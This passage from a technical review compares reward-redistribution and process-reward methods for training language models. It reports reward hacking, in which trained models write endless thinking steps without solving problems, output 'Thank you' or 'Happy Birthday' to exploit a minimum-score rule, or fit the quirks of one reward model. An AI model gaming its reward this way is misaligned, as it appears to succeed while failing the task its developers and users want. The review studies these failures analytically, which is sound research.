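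To justify the weights, the paper bounds the chance that a chosen response has a lower average span reward than a rejected one. It treats the span rewards as independent random variables. If each reward lies in a range of width c, the chosen response has n⁺ spans and the rejected one n⁻, and the expected averages differ by Δ, the chance is at most

exp(−2Δ² / (c²/n⁺ + c²/n⁻))

With twenty spans in each response, c = 1 and Δ = 0.5, the bound is below 1 per cent. But if one early mistake determined the rewards of all the later spans, twenty spans would be no more informative than one, and the bound would be 78 per cent.

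Two spans can have statistically independent rewards without being preferentially independent. In the simpler savings-account example, where the model chooses at random and the judge cares only whether the reason fits, the reason's reward is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability after either recommendation. The two spans' rewards are statistically independent, but the judge's preferred reason depends on the recommendation. Conversely, spans' stand-alone rewards could be strongly correlated because writers who produce good openings also tend to produce good endings.

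The bound doesn't need full independence. Azuma's inequality, a standard extension, requires only that the expected reward of the next span be the same whatever came before. The paper uses this property to define an ideal dataset, and its weights are meant to make the real data behave more like that dataset. A bigger gap in the argument is that the bound concerns average rewards, while the training loss uses a weighted sum.

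In the main experiment, Qwen 2.5 14B helped to train Llama 3.1 8B. Llama averaged 67.4 on six benchmarks, compared with 65.6 with ordinary DPO and 66.2 with a similar method that uses token weights. Random weights lowered the average to 54.8, but they ranged from −1 to 1 and so reversed the sign of about half the span rewards. We would expect any sensible weights to do better.

### Sharing out a fixed total

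Other methods spread an ordinary reward model's score over the response. Attention-based credit, the 2024 method that Cao and colleagues compared with SCAR, divides the score using the reward model's attention weights. RED, published in 2025, uses the change in score from one prefix to the next, so each token's reward depends only on the text up to that token. Attention-based rewards also depend on later text, if only because the score being divided depends on the whole response.

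To set its sentence weights, *S2T-RLHF* replaces each sentence with several alternatives and records the changes in the reward and in the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It uses these changes to estimate an influence vector, which describes how changes in the sentence's meaning affect the reward. It then calculates each sentence's share by solving a set of equations based on Nash bargaining, a theory of how to divide a joint gain. A small network sets the token weights.

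The shares measure how sensitive the reward is to each sentence, which isn't quite the same as the sentence's contribution. In the simplest case, where the influence vectors are at right angles, each share is proportional to the length of its vector. With lengths of 3 and 1 and a total reward of 8, the sentences get 6 and 2. Reversing the first vector, so that changes in meaning that used to raise the reward now lower it, doesn't change the shares. A sentence that makes the response worse can therefore get most of the credit for a response that is good overall.

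When GPT-4o mini judged the responses, S2T-RLHF won about 53 per cent of comparisons with ordinary RLHF and lost 36.5 per cent. Against SCAR, Cao and colleagues' method, it won about 48 per cent and lost 43 per cent. With a separate reward model as the judge, it was almost level with SCAR. A version that divided rewards only among tokens was less stable early in training than one that divided them only among sentences, which supports the paper's argument that finer rewards aren't always better.

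Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, changed GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage A. Their method, DATC, multiplies A by a weight for each token:

wₜ = T · softmaxₜ(A · dₜ / τ)

Here T is the number of tokens, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so the weights average 1. The parameter τ controls how unequal the shares can be. The number dₜ estimates how the reward would change if the model became more likely to choose the token at position t. Hu and colleagues calculate it from the reward model's gradient, which shows how small changes in each token's representation would affect the score of the finished response. The tokens that seem to have helped most get the most reinforcement when the response's reward is high, and those that seem to have done most harm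 get the most discouragement when it is low.

For example, one low-scoring response listed "Tap water" as a factor that supports wildlife in the Amazon, and DATC gave a high weight to "water".

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base with several methods, starting from the same lightly fine-tuned model, and measured how often the results beat reference responses on two benchmarks:

| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
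|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% | 28.5% |
| RED | 13.2% | 22.3% |
| DATC, weights shuffled among tokens | 32.6% | 27.0% |
| DATC | 49.6% | 39.3% |

Shuffling the weights removed the benefit, so the benefit depends on which tokens get which weights. The gains were smaller for the other three models. For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, the AlpacaEval score rose only from 72.8 to 73.7 per cent, which is less than the variation between training runs.

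RED did much worse than GRPO, although its token rewards depend only on earlier text and add up to the right total. One likely reason is that an ordinary reward model's scores for unfinished text can be almost arbitrary, as Rashid and colleagues proved. The comparison covers only one model, so the result may not be typical of RED.

DATC assumes that the effects of small changes to different tokens add up. This is true of any smooth function if the changes are small enough, but the model replaces whole words. As with the half-revised savings-account answers, changing only the recommendation or only the reason can be estimated to lower the reward, even though changing both would raise it.

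### The methods compared

The table lists the text that can affect a span's reward under each method, and the assumption that seems most likely to fail.

| Method | Text that affects a span's reward, besides the span | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained RLHF (Wu and colleagues) | Earlier and later text | Annotators' marks add up to their overall preferences |
| Span-KTO (*The Verification Horizon*) | Earlier text, with a label from the user's next message | The user's message is about the latest response |
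| Learned span rewards (Yin and colleagues) | Earlier text and the number of later spans | Adjusted sums rank responses as averages do |
| Token-level Bradley–Terry model (*TokenRatio*) | Earlier text | Preferences between responses carry over to their tokens |
| Preference distillation (*CTPD*) | Earlier text | Span rewards are statistically independent |
| RED | Earlier text | The reward model can score unfinished text |
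| Attention-based credit and SCAR | Earlier and later text | A token's credit can leave out the rewards of earlier spans |
| *S2T-RLHF* | Earlier and later text | A sentence that strongly affects the reward deserves a large share |
| DATC (Hu and colleagues) | Earlier and later text | The effects of changing different tokens add up |

Only fine-grained RLHF requires a form of preferential independence, which it needs for the marks. The assumption in the row for attention-based credit and SCAR is less obvious because both methods have been accompanied by an argument that they can't change which policy is best.

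### Can redistribution change the best policy?

Cao and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that SCAR has the same best policy as the original reward. The Shapley values of a response's spans add up to its response-level reward, so every policy has the same average total reward as before, and the policy with the highest average stays the same. This reasoning is correct and applies to any redistribution that preserves each response's total.

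The theorem also relies on Ng, Harada and Russell's result on potential-based shaping, but the proof doesn't give a potential. In general there can't be one, because a change in potential depends only on the text up to the end of the span, while a span's Shapley value also depends on the text after it.

This matters because PPO doesn't credit each token with the total reward. In the version that Wu and colleagues describe, the advantage of the token at step t is

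Aₜ = Σ (γλ)^(t′−t) · [rₜ′ + γV(hₜ′) − V(hₜ′₋₁)], summed over t′ ≥ t

where V is the value network's estimate of the rewards still to come, and γ and λ are settings between 0 and 1. If both are 1, the values telescope, and Aₜ is the sum of the rewards from step t onwards minus V(hₜ₋₁). Rewards from before step t don't appear.

Leaving them out is normally harmless, since a token can't change a reward that the earlier text has already fixed. Write R for the total of the rewards before step t. The omitted part of the average update is

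E[R · ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ₋₁)]

where ∇ log π is the change in the model's parameters that makes token yₜ more likely. This is zero if R depends only on the text before yₜ. If R also depends on yₜ or on what follows, it generally isn't zero, and PPO ignores part of the token's effect on the total.

Even the simplest redistribution, which gives every token an equal share, can go wrong in this way. Suppose a model has written nine tokens and can either finish with a tenth, for a total reward of 4, or write eleven more, for a total reward of 2. Finishing with the tenth token is better, but that token gets only a tenth of 4, which is 0.4. If the model continues, the eleven remaining tokens together get eleven twentieths of 2, which is 1.1. An algorithm that counts only the rewards still to come therefore favours continuing.

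The savings-account answers show that the same thing can happen with SCAR. Suppose the reward model gives 2.5 to the reason for B on its own, and 0 to the reason for A or either recommendation on its own. The Shapley values are then:

| Answer | Total reward | Credit for the recommendation | Credit for the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends A, reason for A | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Recommends A, reason for B | 1 | −0.75 | 1.75 |
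| Recommends B, reason for A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends B, reason for B | 2 | −0.25 | 2.25 |

The credits in every row add up to the correct total. But when the model has written "open A" and must choose a reason, PPO counts only the credit for the reason, which is 1.75 for the clashing reason and 1.5 for the fitting one. The clashing reason also lowers the credit for the recommendation from 1.5 to −0.75, but PPO leaves this out because that reward came earlier. The model therefore learns to give the reason for B after either recommendation. Recommending A then earns a total of 1 and recommending B earns 2, so the model settles on recommending B, although the best answer, A with its fitting reason, earns 3 under both the original and the redistributed rewards.

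The error depends on how the reward model scores the fragments. With two spans, the difference in credit between two reasons is half the difference in total reward plus half the difference in the reasons' scores on their own. After "open A", the clashing reason therefore gets more credit if its score on its own is more than 2 higher than the fitting reason's. In two of their experiments, Cao and colleagues kept 20 per cent of the reward for the end of the response. Doing so here raises the threshold from 2 to 3, which is enough to prevent the error. In the summary experiment, they distributed the whole reward by Shapley values.

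SCAR still achieved a higher original reward than the other methods in all three experiments, so any such bias was evidently smaller than the benefit of more detailed credit. But Theorem 3.1 doesn't guarantee this, because it describes the policy that maximises the total, not the one PPO will find.

Crediting every token with the total reward would remove the bias, but every token in a response would again get the same credit, however we divided the reward. We can instead use token rewards that depend only on the text so far, such as RED's changes in prefix score. The rewards from step t onwards then add up to r(y) minus the score of the prefix before step t. That prefix score is already fixed when the model chooses the token, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update. Poor prefix scores therefore don't change which policy is best, though RED's results suggest that they may make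 learning less effective.

S2T-RLHF and DATC raise a different issue because, in practice, both multiply a response's advantage by token weights instead of adding up later rewards. Suppose two responses have the same text up to some token and above-average scores, with advantages of 2 and 1. DATC's weights can range from 0.25 to 4 at its main setting. If the token that leads to the better response gets the lowest weight and the token that leads to the worse one gets the highest, their weighted advantages become 0.5 and 4. If the model samples both equally often, the update makes the token that leads to the worse response more likely than the other. Keeping the average weight at 1 doesn't prevent this, since the weights that balance these two are on other tokens. Hu and colleagues claim only that, when the effects on different tokens add up, their weights increase the predicted gain from a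 small update compared with GRPO.

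## What happens when a model is trained on a sum that does not match the preference?

Dividing a fixed reward among spans keeps the total for each response correct. Many developers instead train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and let the reinforcement-learning algorithm add up the scores. That total is not guaranteed to match the quality of the whole solution. The mismatch is easiest to see in mathematical reasoning, where one wrong step can invalidate everything after it.

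In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) gives the example of a 100-step argument in which each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right. On average, 99 steps are right, but the whole argument is right only 37 per cent of the time.

The sum can still be a good goal, since raising the 99 per cent improves both figures. But maximising the sum can conflict with producing valid arguments. Suppose one model makes exactly one mistake in every argument, while another makes ten mistakes in half of its arguments and none in the rest. Training on the sum favours the first model because it averages 99 correct steps per argument, compared with 95 for the second, yet none of the first model's arguments are valid and half of the second's are.

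### One bad step out of five

Suppose that a process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct. It gives these scores to a five-step solution with one bad step and to two sound solutions whose steps it is less sure about:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, one bad | 0.95, 0.95, 0.10, 0.95, 0.95 | 3.90 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
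| Five sound steps | 0.75 each | 3.75 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Ten sound steps | 0.75 each | 7.50 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.75 |

The sum and the mean rank the flawed solution above the sound one of the same length. The product and the minimum rank these two correctly, but the product ranks the ten-step solution last because every extra step lowers its score.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used the product to choose one of 1,860 solutions to each problem. The chosen solution was correct 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 77.6 per cent when they used the minimum. They noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps.

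Adding the logarithms of the step scores gives the same ranking as multiplying the scores, as it did with the earlier product of marks. The flawed solution gets −2.51 and the five-step sound one gets −1.44. No sum of step rewards can exactly reproduce the ranking given by the minimum, because improving a step matters only if that step is the worst one. This violates preferential independence, as the all-or-nothing proof does.

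Training directly on the product gives the model almost no guidance until its accuracy per step is already high. If each of 100 steps is right 95 per cent of the time, a small gain in that accuracy raises the chance of a fully correct argument only 0.006 times as much as it raises the expected number of correct steps. Emadi proposes starting with the sum and shifting weight to the product as the model improves.

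### Thinking without solving

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on the 800,000 step labels that Lightman and colleagues had released, then used it to train language models. The usual algorithm credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step onwards. One of their examples is a wrong solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. It has three steps of thinking about the approach and six steps of working:

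| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | Credit under their rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (working) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (working) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (working) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (working) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (working) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
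| 9 (working) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The answer is wrong, but the sum gives the thinking steps positive credit and the working steps negative credit. Stopping after the third step would have earned 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt. A correct solution would earn more, but each working step risks a negative score, while thinking steps reliably earn almost 1 each. Models trained on the sum learned to write thinking steps and never solve the problem. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the developer wanted.

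Cheng and colleagues' rule makes a response worth only as much as its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get 0. In the example, steps 1 to 7 would get −0.70. To avoid rewriting the algorithm, the researchers change the scores and still let it add them up:

rᵢ\* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

This gives low scores more weight, and as T approaches 0, only the worst step keeps its score. The last column of the table uses T = 1, which discourages every step and discourages the first wrong step most. The experiments used T = 0.1, which is much closer to a strict minimum.

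The rule has a flaw similar to the one in SCAR's redistribution. Suppose the first step scores 0.5 and the second could score 0.9 or 0.3. The minimum is 0.5 with the 0.9 step and 0.3 with the 0.3 step, so the algorithm should favour the 0.9 step. But the strict rule gives the 0.9 step a credit of 0, because it comes after the worst step, and gives the 0.3 step a credit of 0.3. With T = 0.1, the credits are about 0.02 and 0.26, so the algorithm still favours the worse step. The problem arises when scores are positive, as they usually are in good solutions.

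### Does the minimum prevent reward hacking?

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. They used step scores under the minimum rule, a reward for correct final answers, or both, with known answers for only a tenth of the problems in the last case. The average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Starting model | Before training | Step scores | Final answers | Both |
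|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The paper reports an average of 49.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step scores, but the five results it lists average 48.3. Combining the two rewards improved the model further, but most of that gain came from one small benchmark, AMC23, where its score rose from 60 to 82.5 per cent.

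With summed step scores, training collapsed at step 25, even with final-answer rewards added. By step 80, the average had fallen to about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. When the minimum step score replaced the sum, training on step scores alone remained stable for over 200 training steps and reached the same accuracy as training on final answers in about 30 per cent as many steps.

However, at about step 270 the model also began to exploit the minimum. It wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and the process reward model, which scores each step without seeing what follows, gave these responses high scores. The benchmark results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't reflect this later failure. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented the failure in the main runs.

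Experiments by Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, suggest that summation is only part of the problem. Their method relies on final answers whenever a model's attempts at a problem include both right and wrong ones. It uses step scores only when every attempt fails, because GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from. They also tested versions that always used step scores. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the averages over six benchmarks were:

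| How step scores combine | Step scores always | Step scores only when every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Product for the whole solution | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| Sum from each step onwards | 21.7 | 27.8 |

Ordinary GRPO averaged 24.8. Although the product fits the logic of a proof better, it did much worse than the sum when step scores were the only signal. The formula isn't the only difference between the two, because the sum gives each step its own credit, measured against the average for that problem, while the product gives the whole solution one number. Results for a 7-billion-parameter model were much closer, at 42.0 for GRPO, 40.9 for the product without the restriction and 43.6 for the full method.

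On hard problems, responses from the model trained on the product scored 0.51 with the process reward model used in training but 0.03 with another one. Responses from the model trained with the full method scored 0.20 and 0.14. Both models solved fewer than 2 per cent of these problems. The model trained on the product had evidently learned to write responses that got high scores from one particular reward model, and choosing the right way to combine scores can't correct errors in the scores.

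### Answers whose strengths make up for their weaknesses

The minimum suits a proof, but it would be a poor rule for many open-ended requests. Suppose someone asks for five ideas for a weekend in Lisbon. One answer has four excellent ideas, worth 9 each, and a dull one worth 4, while another has five mediocre ideas worth 5 each. Most people would prefer the first answer, since they can ignore the dull idea. The sum also ranks the first answer higher, 40 to 25, but the minimum ranks the second higher, 5 to 4.

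If a response is scored by its worst idea, improving any other idea doesn't raise the score, and adding another idea never does. The first answer would score higher without the dull idea, and just as high if only one of the excellent ideas were then kept. A model trained on this score would learn to say little and avoid risks.

Some weaknesses in open-ended answers outweigh everything else. If one idea is to swim somewhere with deadly currents, four excellent ideas don't make up for it. A sum could represent this with a large enough penalty, as with critical translation errors, but the step scores from a process reward model usually have too narrow a range to impose such a penalty on a long response.

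### What a true sum saves

Researchers who learn step rewards from totals usually assume that the totals really are sums. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, state the assumption openly:

R(τ) ≈ Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ)

Here R(τ) is the reward for a whole trajectory τ, and r̂ depends only on the current state and action. The paper's examples are the distance a robot runs, the time a journey takes and the number of products a factory makes, all of which are sums by definition. According to the paper, if the reward has no structure of this kind, a learner may in the worst case have to try every possible trajectory.

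Suppose a response has 20 slots with two options each. If each option adds a fixed reward regardless of the other choices, the total rewards of 21 well-chosen responses are enough to work out those of the other million or so. If the options can interact arbitrarily, even knowing the rewards of all but one response isn't enough to infer the last.

Even when the assumption holds, the totals may not determine the step rewards, because a dataset has far more steps than totals. Ren and colleagues' method predicts each total from a random sample of K of the T steps, scaled up by T/K. They prove that this amounts to fitting the totals while penalising step rewards that vary within a trajectory. For example, if a four-step trajectory has a total of 8 and the method samples two steps, rewards of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give the right total for every sample. With rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0, half the samples give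 16 and half give 0, so the average squared error is 64. The method therefore favours even rewards, whether or not the steps contributed equally.

### When labels for outcomes are nearly as good as labels for steps

The main theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* relies on the same assumption. It supposes that each step has a true reward, which depends on the state and the action, and that the learner sees only the totals for n recorded trajectories of H steps. The learner fits step rewards to these totals. For any policy, the error in its estimated average reward is then at most proportional to

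H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R| / δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in some state and how often the recorded data contain that action in that state.

Totals are enough, even though errors in different steps could cancel in the recorded data but not elsewhere. The proof relies on the fact that different histories can lead to the same state. Suppose two histories lead to one state, and the fitted rewards are 1 too high for the first and 1 too low for the second. The same continuation can follow either history, and its error can't cancel both of these errors. At least one total must therefore be wrong, and this will be visible in the data if they cover both cases.

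When the state is all the text so far, no two histories lead to the same state, and the paper acknowledges that covering each step becomes as hard as covering whole responses. Suppose each recorded response contains 20 random two-way choices, and a new policy always takes the first option. C is 2 if the state is just the number of choices made, but about a million if the state includes the text.

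For text, we can always construct a per-step reward by putting the whole reward on the last token, but the resulting guarantee is too weak to be of much use. A strong guarantee requires the more demanding assumption that step rewards ignore most of the earlier text. The paper's results for pairwise comparisons and DPO also depend on a per-step reward existing. In those results, the Bradley–Terry model introduces a factor of e^(2V), where V is the largest possible reward. For V = 5, this factor is about 22,000.

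*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, in its setting, checking a chain of n steps takes about n/ln n times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels. This advantage for step labels is within the factors that the theorem ignores. The ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps, which matches the paper's experiment, and 21.7 for 100 steps.

Emadi reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in a setting where C grows exponentially with length. Each later step partly obscures whether an earlier one was good, multiplying the remaining information about the earlier step by a factor η. In one example, 10,000 recorded outcomes are informative about steps up to roughly 47 places from the end if η is 0.85, and 72 if η is 0.90. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with a step's distance from the end.

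How closely the steps determine the outcome also matters. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that writes out its reasoning before predicting whether a solution is right. It proves that accurate predictions require this reasoning to contain information about which steps are correct, but only if step correctness largely determines the outcome and the outcome can't be predicted from superficial clues. Judgments of open-ended answers often fail the first condition, because a reader may like an answer for reasons largely unrelated to whether each sentence is correct.

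### Expected success as a reward for steps

Many developers get step rewards by having a model finish a partial solution several times and counting how often it succeeds. This estimates the Q-function, the expected final reward after a given step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that summing Q-values as step rewards can lead to the wrong policy. Summing advantages, the changes in expected reward that each step causes, doesn't have this problem.

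The paper's counterexample uses a response with two parts, an opening and an ending. The endings earn 1 or 0 after opening 1, and 0.67 or 0.5 after opening 2. The Q-values and advantages come from a reference model that always writes opening 1 and always chooses the worse ending.

| Response | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening 1, better ending | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
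| Opening 1, worse ending | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Opening 2, better ending | 0.67 | 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17 | 0.5 + 0.17 = 0.67 |
| Opening 2, worse ending | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |

The sum of Q-values is highest for opening 2 with its better ending, which earns only 0.67. The sum counts the ending twice, once in the expected result of the opening and again when the ending arrives. The advantages telescope, so they add up to the true reward minus the reference model's average reward, which is 0 here. Unlike the main theorem, this result holds even if the steps don't have stand-alone rewards.

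The guarantee applies to a learner that maximises the whole sum. A learner that chose each part by that part's advantage alone would still pick opening 2, which has an advantage of 0.5 against 0.

Knox and colleagues examined a case in which developers use advantages as rewards without realising it. If people judge fragments by regret, a model fitted to their choices learns how much worse each action is than the best one available. With a perfect fit, the best action always scores 0 and every worse action scores less. Training on these scores as if they were rewards still produces the best policy, because the total is 0 only if every action chosen is a best one. Learning may also be faster, since each score immediately shows whether an action was a mistake.

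If the fit is imperfect, the best action's score may be above or below 0. This can keep an agent going round a loop with a positive total or make it finish too soon, just as adding a constant to every step reward can. Knox and colleagues compared agents that added up the scores with agents that simply took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75. Text never returns to an earlier state, but similar errors could still favour long or short responses.

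### Comparisons at equal cost

Step rewards often make each training update more useful, but each update can also take far more computation. If a solution has five equally long steps and a developer samples eight continuations after each of the first four, the continuations contain 16 times as many tokens as the solution.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared methods under the same budget of generated tokens or training time, in 1,668 runs on six models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewarding steps based on sampled continuations beat ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. However, it ended 14.3 percentage points behind with equal tokens and 7.8 points behind with equal training time. None of four kinds of dense reward beat GRPO, even with equal training time.

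Cheng and colleagues also count updates when they find that step scores need only 30 per cent as many training steps. That count excludes the compute used to run the process reward model and the work of collecting the human labels used to train it.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found a large benefit from step rewards for small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy on its 1,319 test questions depended on how the researchers weighted the two rewards:

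| Weight on step rewards | Weight on final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 33.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |

Giving step rewards a small weight worked worse than giving them none, which is hard to explain if step rewards simply add useful information. The drop may reflect variation between training runs. Using step rewards alone had a ten-point advantage, but whether that would hold under a fixed budget depends on how much the step rewards cost to produce.

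The equal-budget study found that training on problems the model had about an even chance of solving gave an improvement that held up, raising accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. But ordinary GRPO came within half a point of these results when its initial learning rate was doubled, so a dense reward that beats a poorly tuned baseline by a point or two may not have improved credit assignment.
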